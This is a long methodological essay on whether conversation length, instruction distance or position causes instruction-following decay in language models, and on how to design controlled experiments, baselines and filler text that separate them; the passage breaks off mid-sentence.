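# Conversation length and instruction distance as controlled variables in tests of instruction following

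## Why a falling compliance curve does not show that length is the cause

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each reply, it receives the whole conversation so far as one input. That input contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and, usually at the top, a system prompt in which a developer sets out how the assistant should behave. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

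Users and developers often give constraints, which are instructions that should stay in force for later replies, such as "never use bullet points" or "always answer in French". A short program can check many constraints by counting words or searching for a bullet character. The benchmark IFEval introduced 25 types of checkable constraint in 2023, and IFBench later added 58, according to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). No program can reliably check tone or persona, so researchers usually have a second language model judge those. Both methods give each reply a yes or a no, and the compliance rate is the share of scored replies that satisfy the constraint.

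A compliance rate means little without knowing how often replies would satisfy the constraint without the instruction. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measured this for constraints that forbid a particular word, such as "very". The model they tested met such constraints about 94% of the time without being asked.

Compliance often falls as a conversation goes on. This fall is called compliance decay, whatever its cause. A falling curve alone can't show that the conversation got too long for the model, although most people who see one conclude this and may be right.

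### Two falling curves

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took their constraints from real chats and threw out any that models tend to satisfy by default. For each of 200 invented people, a language model wrote 50 questions about that person's activities through a day. Every version of the test uses the same questions and changes only the constraints. A reply succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint in force at that turn. Another language model judged the replies, after classifying about 94% of trial answers correctly.

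| Regime | What happens to the constraints | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One at the start, never changed | 26% |
| Tuples | Three at the start, never changed | 38% |
| Add | One at the start, more every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% |
| Replace | A new one displaces the old every 5 or 10 turns | Accuracy recovers at each replacement |
| Everything | Random additions and replacements | 27% |

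These figures are averages over eleven models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in Single, Replace and Everything, but 25% in Tuples and 40% in Add.

The StateWise curve is shorter and smoother. Varshney and Yadav were developing a way to train models to track changing constraints. Before any training, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 240 scripted conversations, using programs for all the checking. The model satisfied 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn, 77.1% at the fourth and 65.3% at the eighth, falling by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points from each turn to the next.

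Neither experiment isolates length, although both falls are real and are a concern for anyone who needs a rule to hold at turn 50. In the StateWise diagnostic, each conversation opens with one or two constraints, and later turns add, amend or withdraw constraints, with up to three active at a time. Half of the conversations include a digression and a return to the task. The conversations run from four to eight turns, so only the longest contribute to the last point on the curve. The eighth turn therefore differs from the first in what the user is asking, how many rules apply and which conversations are in the sample.

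SEQUOR's Single regime is a much cleaner test, since the constraint doesn't change after turn 1. But by turn 50 the question is different, and the input also contains 49 of the model's own replies. In addition, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues gave the model a sliding window of the history, so an opening constraint could drop out of the input. They point out that this can't explain the fall in the Everything regime, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns. That argument doesn't cover Single, where the constraint appears only at turn 1.

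The most useful evidence comes from the Replace regime, which changes the constraint every ten turns. At turn 41, the model has 40 turns of history behind it, yet accuracy on the new constraint returns to about its first-turn level. If length alone caused the decline, accuracy on the new constraint should be low too. The old constraint must therefore be harder to follow because it lies further back or because the model has already broken it a few times and those replies are still in view. Replacing a constraint changes both factors at once, so the regime can't separate them. The long history still does some harm, because accuracy often falls faster after a replacement than it did after turn 1.

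### The attention explanation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of why length might matter. Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, which most later work calls turns. One copy played the user and the other was the assistant under test, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Afterwards, at each round, they replaced the user's message with a fixed question and scored the assistant's new answer. A fixed final request used this way is called a probe. Across 200 conversations, the scores fell steadily from round to round, which Li and colleagues named instruction drift. The assistant also began to follow the system prompt of the copy playing the user.

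The probe was the same at every round, so harder questions can't explain that curve. In this respect, the design is better than many later ones. But the conversation before the probe changed in content as well as length. Li and colleagues also ran a check with the partner's system prompt empty, and concluded that the partner's persona had not caused the drift.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all the weights were equal, a system prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* further tokens would receive a share of *P*/(*P* + *t*). A 50-token prompt would get half of the attention after another 50 tokens and less than 5% after a thousand. They tracked the real share in one component of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations.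 It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They called this attention decay and proposed it as the cause of instruction drift, but said they had only seen the two occur together.

They also increased the model's attention to the system prompt, and compliance improved. This is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline than it looks, because extra weight on an instruction could raise compliance no matter what had lowered it.

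Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the idea more directly in small models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states stayed as the text continued. The gap shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens. Boosting attention to the prompt just enough to offset the dilution caused by the added text removed most of the shrinkage. So added text can weaken a prompt's effect on a model's internal states, even when the text is unrelated to the prompt.

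The evidence linking the internal trace to behaviour is weaker. Xiang ran eight-turn conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model told to answer only in French, and 78% stayed in French throughout. With a boost that grew with the length of the text, the figure was 84% or 91%, depending on the boost's strength. Each condition had only 32 conversations, and Xiang treats the difference as a trend. A constant boost did about as well. Xiang also found that raw attention weights, which Li and colleagues had plotted, are a poor measure of how much information from a prompt gets through, because trained models put a lot of weight on tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt.

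The decay in compliance also doesn't look much like forgetting in the everyday sense. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked models to restate the constraint in a side branch of the same conversation. The models could do so in 88.6% of the failures observed.

### What else changes with the turn number

Suppose a user opens with "Never use bullet points" and asks what a rental deposit is. The assistant explains in a paragraph. At turn 3 the user also asks for replies under 80 words. At turn 4 the user asks what to check before moving in, and the assistant mistakenly answers with a bulleted list, but the user doesn't object. At turn 6 the subject changes to job hunting. At turn 8 the user asks for a comparison of three job offers by salary, hours and commute, and the assistant answers in bullets.

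Imagine a thousand conversations of this shape, with compliance at 95% on turn 1 and 65% on turn 8. At least six things have changed in between, and any of them could produce the whole fall:

- The input has more tokens in it, perhaps 1,500 where there were a few dozen, so the constraint is a smaller part of what the model reads.
- The constraint is seven turns back. Here this distance grows in step with total length, because the user stated the constraint at the very beginning, but in other conversations the two can come apart.
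- The topic is different. The user gave the rule while asking about flats, and the model may treat it as a rule about flats.
- The request is harder to answer without bullets. Three offers on three criteria is the sort of thing people usually set out as a list, and the model might have done so at turn 1 as well.
- Two constraints apply where there was one, and a limit of 80 words favours clipped, list-like answers.
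- The bulleted reply from turn 4 is still in the input. Language models tend to continue the patterns they find there, so one violation makes the next more likely.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) investigated a falling curve in medical question answering, where the score measures correct answers rather than compliance. They gave five models real patients' questions and follow-ups, and all five scored lower on the third question than on the first. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100. They then replaced the models' earlier replies with the ones physicians had given. If the models' own mistakes had lowered the scores, this should have raised them, but three of the five models scored even lower, with GPT-5 falling to 50.0. The swap also shortened the history, because the physicians' replies averaged 62 words and the models' averaged 227 or more, and this didn't restore the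 scores either. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are mostly just harder. That seems the best reading, although the swap changed the style of the history as well as its accuracy and length.

What the user says in the intervening turns also affects compliance. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop research proposals under fixed constraints over six turns. The user either said only "Continue." or kept pushing for changes such as more novelty or one more component. Adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4, although the number of turns was the same. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), neither long irrelevant context nor a longer single prompt by itself explained how much worse models did on programming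 tasks over several turns. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 6% in ten turns, but the number of active constraints was also growing over those turns.

Some curves do not fall at all. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 10 turns and found no detectable effect of length, and the models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. They had written the earlier assistant replies in advance and chosen the number of constraints separately from the number of turns, which takes two items off the list above. Zhu and Yuan's average barely moved, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, although they had deliberately made the later turns more complex. (One of their seven models did lose 10 points.)

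These results do not prove that length is harmless. Ten or twelve turns is far fewer than fifty. Xu and colleagues also kept a conversation only if a strong model could satisfy every constraint at the end of it in at least one of eight attempts, which may have removed some of the conversations in which length did the most harm. A flat curve is also as ambiguous as a falling one, because two opposing influences can cancel out. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, models followed their instructions as well or better on longer tasks, but the researchers had filled the conversation history with replies that already obeyed the instructions, which the models could imitate.

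### The causal question

What one wants to know is this: what would compliance on this same probe have been if only the length had differed?

*Y*(*h*) is 1 if the reply to the probe complies after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of length is the average of *Y*(long) − *Y*(short), where the model, constraint and probe are the same and the two histories differ in no relevant way except length. A compliance curve gives the average at turn 8 minus the average at turn 1, where the requests differ and the histories differ in half a dozen ways. The two numbers might agree, but the curve doesn't show whether they do.

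Language models are unusually well suited to testing whether length causes a drop in compliance. A doctor cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but an experimenter can send a model the same probe after a short history and again after a long one, as many times as the budget allows. Changing only the length is difficult, however, because the added text also has a topic, a style and replies that obey or break the constraint.

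Experimenters have three main ways to test what causes the drop in compliance. They can lengthen the conversation with filler turns unrelated to the constraint or the probe and see whether compliance falls. They can move the constraint earlier or later while keeping the rest of the text the same, which changes its distance from the probe but not the length of the conversation. Or they can repeat the constraint shortly before the probe and see how much of the lost compliance returns.

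## Defining length, distance and position as separate variables

Take a conversation in which the user states one constraint, once, and which ends with a probe. Let *b* be the number of tokens before the constraint and *a* the number of tokens between the constraint and the probe. The constraint and the probe are short, and they are the same in every version of the conversation, so their own tokens can be left out of the count. The total length is then

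*L* = *b* + *a*

The instruction distance is *a*. The constraint's position is *b*, counted from the start of the conversation. Some researchers prefer the fraction *b*/*L*, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 just before the probe.

If the constraint is in the system prompt or the opening message, *b* is zero and *L* equals *a*, so each token of filler after the constraint adds one to both length and distance. SEQUOR's Single regime had this arrangement, and running it for five thousand turns instead of fifty would not have separated the effects of the two variables. An experimenter can only separate them by putting some of the filler before the constraint.

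### A grid of lengths and distances

Each planned version of the conversation is an arm of the experiment. The table gives the total length of nine possible arms, where 8k means 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens before the constraint (*b*) | *a* = 0 | *a* = 8k | *a* = 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8k | 16k |
| 8k | 8k | 16k | 24k |
| 16k | 16k | 24k | 32k |

Arms in the same column have the same distance. In both (*b*, *a*) = (0, 8k) and (8k, 8k), the constraint lies 8,000 tokens before the probe, but the second conversation is twice as long. Arms on a diagonal from bottom left to top right have the same length. For example, (16k, 0), (8k, 8k) and (0, 16k) are all 16,000 tokens long, with the constraint right before the probe, halfway through and at the start, respectively.

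Suppose that an experimenter runs these arms, plus one with no filler at all, and gets the following compliance rates. (The numbers are invented.)

| Arm (*b*, *a*) | Total length | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 95% |
| (0, 8k) | 8k | 85% |
| (8k, 8k) | 16k | 82% |
| (16k, 0) | 16k | 89% |
| (0, 16k) | 16k | 75% |

Doubling the length at a fixed distance lowers compliance by 3 percentage points, while moving the constraint from just before the probe to the top at a fixed length lowers it by 14. Someone who always put the constraint at the top would have seen compliance fall from 95% to 85% to 75% as conversations got longer, and might well have attributed the whole drop to length.

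### Why the three effects cannot all be estimated

It's tempting to go further and ask how much of the loss is due to length, how much to distance and how much to position. If the effects are linear, the experiment can't answer this, however many arms it has. The invented rates fit all of these accounts exactly:

- Every 8k of length costs 3 points and every 8k of distance costs another 7. Position doesn't matter.
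- Every 8k of length costs 10 points, but every 8k by which the constraint comes later wins back 7. Distance doesn't matter.
- Every 8k of distance costs 10 points and every 8k of position costs 3. Length doesn't matter.

The accounts also agree about every other cell in the grid, so filling in the rest of it would not help. To see why, write the compliance rate as *m* + *pL* + *qa* + *rb*, where *p*, *q* and *r* are the effects of length, distance and position. Substituting *b* + *a* for *L* gives

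*m* + (*p* + *q*)*a* + (*p* + *r*)*b*

The data determine the two sums in brackets, but many different values of *p*, *q* and *r* produce the same sums. Demographers have the same problem with age, year of birth and current year, because any two of them fix the third.

The experimenter can still safely report the effect of adding filler after the constraint (*p* + *q*), of adding it before the constraint (*p* + *r*), and of moving the constraint within a conversation of fixed length (*q* − *r*). These effects describe the results of what the experimenter did, which is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a developer deciding whether to move a rule closer to the user's latest message needs only *q* − *r*.

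Calling the 3-point loss "the effect of length" assumes that *r* is zero, meaning that the constraint's distance from the start makes no difference. This is doubtful because models often use information at the start or end of a long input better than information in the middle. The constraint comes first in (0, 8k) and is in the middle in (8k, 8k), so part of the loss may come from moving it away from the start. An experimenter can reduce this problem by putting some text before the constraint in every arm, for example by comparing (2k, 8k) with (10k, 8k), but must still assume that *r* is zero.

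Nonlinear effects of length, distance and position are easier to tell apart than linear ones. If compliance collapsed in every arm longer than 16k tokens, however those tokens were split before and after the instruction, the collapse would follow a diagonal of the grid. Neither a distance effect nor a position effect would naturally produce that pattern. The linear trends would still be impossible to separate.

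### Two experiments that fill in part of the grid

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, ran a version of this design on reasoning problems. They split each problem into the evidence, such as the values of 50 variables, and the question, such as the sum of three of them. The evidence corresponds to the constraint, and the question to the probe. They then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of blank space.

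When the space came between the evidence and the question, which raises *L* and *a* together, Llama-3.1-8B lost 48% on the variable-adding task and Mistral-7B lost 30% on school mathematics. When the space came before the evidence, which raises *L* and *b* and keeps the evidence next to the question, the largest loss on any task was 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Du and colleagues conclude that input length itself hurts performance. Their results support that, given the usual assumption about position, but they also suggest that distance separately hurts performance. On the two tasks with the heaviest losses, moving the evidence next to the question recovered a good part of the loss.

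They then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, and accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by at least 7.9% on every task. The filler therefore doesn't do all its harm by drawing attention away from the evidence. The test doesn't separate length from distance, because the masked filler lay between the evidence and the question. When the filler was unmasked blank space, three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, mostly lost less accuracy than the two small ones, and GPT-4o and Gemini lost none on the variable-adding task. All five models are old by now, and the tasks measured how well they solve problems, not how well they obey rules.

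Other researchers have used only the half of the design that puts filler first. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) starts with a passage of up to 256 tokens that contains the answer, then adds unrelated passages before it until the total reaches 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The paper describes this as isolating total length, but it raises *L* and *b* together.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a constraint placed in a file of standing rules, which programmers often keep for a coding agent to read at the start of each session. The rule told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. In one set of conditions, the rule stayed near the top while the file grew from 25 to 500 lines. In another, the file stayed at 250 lines while the rule moved from line 2 to line 250 in five steps. A few other conditions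 changed both. Neither file size nor rule position made a detectable difference over 1,650 sessions, which used Claude models from 2026. But the agent reads the file before it looks at any code, so the distance between the rule and each function also includes the intervening part of the session. A couple of hundred lines is probably a modest share of that distance, so the experiment covers only a small part of the possible combinations of length and distance.

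### Turns and tokens

The identity also holds for turns, since the turns before the constraint and the turns after it add up to the total. But a conversation with more turns usually has more tokens, so turns and tokens are hard to separate.

The number of turns could itself affect whether a model follows an instruction. Each turn adds a new request, which the model may treat as replacing earlier ones, and a reply, in which the model has another chance to break the instruction. Each message also begins with formatting markers that identify the speaker.

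To test this, an experimenter can keep the text the same and vary the number of turns it is divided into. For example, 16,000 tokens of filler can make 5 turns of 3,200 tokens, 20 turns of 800 or 80 turns of 200. The simplest method is to write 80 short exchanges and merge them. For the 20-turn arm, the experimenter puts every four questions into one message and their four answers into one reply. This keeps the words the same but changes their order slightly, since the model reads four questions in a row. The tokens that mark turn boundaries also add length, so the 80-turn arm will be a few hundred tokens longer than the others unless the experimenter trims it.

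Pasting the entire exchange into a single user message removes all the turn boundaries, but it also changes the apparent speaker, because replies that had looked like the model's own become text quoted by the user. If the single message and the 80-turn arm give different results, either change could be responsible. The 5-turn arm is a better comparison for the 80-turn arm because it keeps the speakers the same.

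The number of tokens equals the number of turns times the average tokens per turn, so when the token total is fixed, more turns means shorter turns on average. An experimenter who finds lower compliance in the 80-turn arm can say that dividing the same text into more turns reduces compliance. This comparison cannot show whether the cause is the number of boundaries or the shortness of the turns.

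*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot et al., 2026) tests how well models collaborate, which is a different skill from compliance, with a fixed token budget. Two models play a cooperative game in which each has information the other lacks. In one game, each sees a chess position from the same match, and they have to work out which came earlier. In another, one player describes a photograph and the other has to pick it out of six. Each player may write 128 tokens in total. Every message counts as a turn, so a two-turn game allows each player one message of 128 tokens, and a 16-turn game allows each player eight messages of 16 tokens.

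In most cases, the five models did no better at these games with more turns, and all of them did worse in the picture games. More turns should never hurt, because players can split their two-turn message across the extra turns and can also ask each other questions. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% at two turns to 58.8% at 16 when it could reason before answering, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% when it couldn't. In the one game with large gains, players try to find the record that appears in both of their lists. The extra turns there mostly gave them more guesses, and with 16 turns a program that guessed at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

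The models did not use their whole budget, though. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro took fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, and each player wrote fewer tokens in total as the number of permitted turns rose. The falling scores therefore partly reflect players who stopped too early, even though all conditions had the same token limit. A compliance experiment can avoid this problem because the experimenter can write the filler in advance and count its tokens.

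### Splitting one instruction over several turns

A much larger effect of turns appears in the work of Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 600 tasks from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and cut each instruction into pieces, or shards, with one item of information in each. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and supplies the numbers later, at most one shard per turn. The experiment had three main arms:

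- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Sharded: the shards spread over several turns, with another language model playing the user and choosing which to reveal next.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores in the sharded arm were on average 39% lower than in the full arm. Scores in the concatenated arm were 95.1% of those in the full arm. Laban's team later tested newer models and found a smaller drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

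The concatenated arm is there to rule out one explanation. Cutting up and rewording an instruction might lose information or make it harder to understand, and then scores would fall even with all the shards in one message. They hardly did. (Some of this is due to selection, because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the full version in trial runs. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the two arms more alike.)

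The concatenated arm does not show that length or the number of turns caused the drop, because the sharded conversation not only has more turns and tokens but also starts with a request that nobody could answer properly. Models often answer anyway, filling the gaps with guesses, and then build on their own mistakes. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

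Length doesn't seem to explain most of the drop. All the tasks fitted within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models to cope better with sharded tasks, and conversations before training averaged between 975 and 1,905 tokens over about five turns. Laban and colleagues also split 31 instructions into one to eight shards, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as there were two. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they warn that they had picked unusually complex instructions for this test, which may be why so much of the loss comes at the first split.

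They also tried a task in which the model had all the information it needed at every turn. The user supplied a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. Splitting the document did not lower scores. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document at once and 40.9 with it in pieces, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. The lower scores in the other tasks therefore probably come more from the missing information and how the models handle it than from having multiple turns.

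Two more arms repeated what the user had already said. In Snowball, each message restated all the earlier shards and added the new one. In Recap, a normal sharded conversation ended with an extra message that listed every shard. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks.

| Arm | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
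| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the gap between sharded and full, and Snowball recovered between a fifth and a third. Comparing Recap with the concatenated arm helps separate length from distance. Both end with a message listing everything the model needs, so the distance is zero in both, and the main difference is that Recap has a conversation before that message. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in Recap than in the concatenated arm, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Distance can't explain these drops, so something about the earlier conversation must have caused them.

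The comparison is imperfect. The Recap message also told the model that its previous answers were wrong. Laban and colleagues scored each conversation by its best answer, so part of Recap's gain over the sharded arm may come from the extra attempt.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the length of earlier replies lowered scores. They took finished sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the last reply again. On a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply, the gain was 0.068. The extra tokens therefore made almost no difference when the number of turns was fixed. The content of the replies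 had a modest effect. Across all 2,973 conversations tested with the short replacement, the average gain was 0.027.

### The two baselines

None of these comparisons means much without two reference arms.

The fresh-context baseline, cell (0, 0) in the grid, consists of the constraint and the probe with nothing before or between them. It measures how often the model complies without any other conversation. In the earlier bullet-point example, compliance falls from 95% on the opening question to 65% on the job offers. If the model complies only 70% of the time when the job question comes straight after the rule in a fresh context, the conversation accounts for 5 points of the drop and the change of question for the other 25. Each probe therefore needs its own baseline. The constraint should have the same wording as in the long arms and appear in the same place, either the system prompt or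 a user message.

The no-constraint baseline is the same conversation with the constraint removed. It measures how often replies would comply through chance or habit. In McMillan's test, agents without the file of rules wrote 1,669 functions, and none began with the required comment, so any compliance in the other arms was due to the instruction. Most rules that people care about have a higher baseline. For example, the model nearly always obeyed StateWise's ban on "very" without being asked, which left hardly any room for the instruction to show an effect.

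One no-constraint baseline at the start is not enough, because filler can change a model's habits. Write *C* for the compliance rate with the constraint and *N* for the rate without it. The difference *C* − *N* is what the instruction adds in a given arm. Here are two invented experiments on the ban on bullet points:

| Experiment | Arm | *C* | *N* | *C* − *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler full of lists | Fresh context | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
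| | After 16k tokens | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Filler in plain paragraphs | Fresh context | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| | After 16k tokens | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

With filler full of lists, compliance falls by 20 points, but the instruction's effect is unchanged. The drop occurs because the filler makes the model more likely to write lists, with or without the instruction. With filler in plain paragraphs, compliance stays at 90%, but the instruction loses most of its measurable effect because the model is copying the style of the conversation. A researcher without the baseline would miss this change. The difference is less informative when compliance without the instruction is near 100%, because the instruction can add little, so it is best to report *C* and *N* as well.

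Laban and colleagues' full arm serves the same purpose as a fresh-context baseline. They did not need a no-constraint arm, because a model would not solve the snowball problem by default without the numbers.

### Which comparison supports which claim

In the table, pairs in brackets are (*b*, *a*), and filler, constraint and probe are otherwise the same in the arms compared.

| Claim | Comparison | What it leaves open |
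|---|---|---|
| Compliance falls as text builds up after an opening constraint | (0, 0), (0, 8k) and (0, 16k) | Whether length or distance is responsible |
| Text before the constraint lowers compliance | (0, 8k) and (8k, 8k) | Whether length or the later position is responsible |
| Total length lowers compliance | (0, 8k) and (8k, 8k), assuming that position has no effect of its own | Whether that assumption is true |
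| In a conversation of fixed length, a constraint further back is followed less often | (16k, 0), (8k, 8k) and (0, 16k) | Whether distance from the probe or closeness to the start is responsible |
| Dividing the same text into more turns lowers compliance | 16k tokens in 5, 20 and 80 turns | Whether the number of turns or their shortness is responsible |
| More tokens lower compliance at a fixed number of turns | 20 turns of 200 tokens and 20 turns of 800 | Whether length or distance is responsible, if the constraint comes first |
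| Revealing a task bit by bit lowers scores | Sharded and concatenated | Whether turns, tokens, missing information or the model's early answers are responsible |
| The conversation, and not the difficulty of the probe, lowers compliance | Each long arm and the fresh-context baseline for the same probe | Which feature of the conversation is responsible |
| The instruction has less effect after a long conversation | *C* − *N* in the long arm and *C* − *N* in fresh context | Which feature of the conversation is responsible |

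## Choosing what the filler text contains

An experimenter who adds 8,000 tokens of filler has to choose what it contains, and the content can affect compliance more than the amount. Recipes, newspaper articles and blank space can all add the same length, but recipes also show the model many lists, which could make it less likely to follow the ban on bullet points.

Filler turns should be unrelated to the constraint and the probe. An inserted turn that resembles, competes with or contradicts the constraint or the facts needed to answer the probe is a distractor turn. Distractor turns are worth testing because real conversations contain many of them, but a fall in compliance after them is poor evidence that length caused the fall.

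| Content | What it keeps fixed | What it changes besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | There are no words, so no topic, style or instructions | Long blank stretches are rare in ordinary text, and the model may handle them oddly |
| Random words or numbers | There is no argument or story to follow | The input looks like data or noise, and the model may comment on it |
| One repeated sentence | Topic and wording are the same at every length | The repetition is a strong pattern that the model may continue |
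| Unrelated prose | The input reads like ordinary text | The prose has its own topic, format and language |
| Copies of the relevant text | There is no new information | Each copy of a constraint restates it, so the instruction distance shrinks to almost nothing |
| Competing or contradictory statements | Topic and format match the relevant text | The model must choose between rivals, and the correct answer may change |

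An experimenter can check how much the filler's content matters with a token-matched control, an arm with the same number of tokens as the test arm but different content. If two kinds of neutral filler give the same compliance rate at the same length, their content probably has little effect on compliance. If the rates differ, at least one filler is affecting compliance through something other than its length.

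### Padding a reasoning task

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) made an early comparison of filler types in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote true-or-false questions that need two facts and put each fact in its own paragraph. In one question, Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, who is younger than Julian Barton, and the model must decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They padded the two paragraphs from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, using copies of the same paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, or passages from unrelated books.

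Average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68 when padding extended the input to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only copies of the relevant text, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with this padding. Since a model doesn't have to find the relevant text among irrelevant text in this case, the drop is fairly good evidence that length, or at least repetition, did some harm.

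For most models, the book passages hurt performance more than the similar paragraphs did, although Levy and colleagues had expected the books to be easier to ignore. One likely reason is that they had left out any similar paragraph that mentioned a person from the question, to avoid contradictions. The remaining paragraphs looked like the evidence but contained no competing answer.

They also found something close to compliance decay. The prompts told the models to answer "True" or "False", but as the input grew, some models more often gave neither, frequently replying that the text didn't contain enough information. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, most models increasingly put the answer first. The models may have failed to answer "True" or "False" just because they couldn't find the facts, but that wouldn't explain the reversed order. These models date from 2023, so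 the size of the effects is weak evidence about current ones.

### Whitespace and masked filler

Before their experiments with blank space, Du and colleagues put essays between the evidence and the question. Llama-3.1-8B lost 59 points on the variable-adding task within about 7,000 tokens. Failing to find the evidence doesn't seem to be the main cause of such losses. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama could still copy 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, without error, but its accuracy in answering those questions fell by 24.2%.

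Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace, and then masked the filler altogether. Masking depends on how a model keeps track of word order. Each token has a position number, and the attention between two tokens depends on both their content and the gap between their numbers. Suppose that the evidence fills positions 1 to 100, the filler the next 30,000, and the question starts at position 30,101. Masking then works as follows:

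1. The experimenter leaves the position numbers alone, so the question still starts at 30,101.
2. Whenever the model computes attention, the experimenter forces the weight on every filler token to zero.
3. The remaining weights still have to add up to one, so the evidence and the question share all the attention between them.

With the filler masked, the model reads the same words as in the short version, and only the position numbers differ. Accuracy still fell with 30,000 masked tokens, and Llama lost 50 points on two of the tasks. Du and colleagues took this as further evidence that length itself harms performance.

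Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. In training, a model sees two tokens 30,000 positions apart only when there are about 30,000 readable tokens between them. In a masked input, the position numbers jump from 100 to 30,101 with no readable tokens between them. The model has never encountered such an input, so it may do badly because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it is long.

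To test whether masking isolates the harm done by length, Liu left the same filler visible. Each text contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ended by asking for the code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. If masking does isolate that harm, visible filler should be at least as harmful as masked filler, because it puts the same distance between the sentence and the question and can also distract the model.

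Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of it, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, found the code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. For the random numbers, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points. Liu concludes that masking does not control for length, and that anyone making a claim about length should include visible neutral text at the same positions.

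The argument is convincing for retrieval, where the model only has to find a fact and repeat it, but less complete for reasoning. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but did not test visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens for comparison. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral filler and 53.9% with the filler masked. With visible whitespace, which seems like the purest filler, it scored only 36.0%.

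That result weakens both the whitespace and the masking evidence for a pure length effect. It doesn't affect the evidence from the essays, which are ordinary visible prose and hurt Llama's performance badly on reasoning tasks. The two papers are also closer on the mechanism than their titles suggest, since Du and colleagues link the masked losses to models' uneven training on different positions. They disagree about whether those losses also occur in ordinary long inputs. In Liu's retrieval task they mostly don't, although one of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% with only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

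### Competition for attention

Liu's alternative explanation is competition. The earlier calculation of how a system prompt's share of attention shrinks assumed that every token gets equal weight. In a real model, each token gets a score, and the share going to the evidence is

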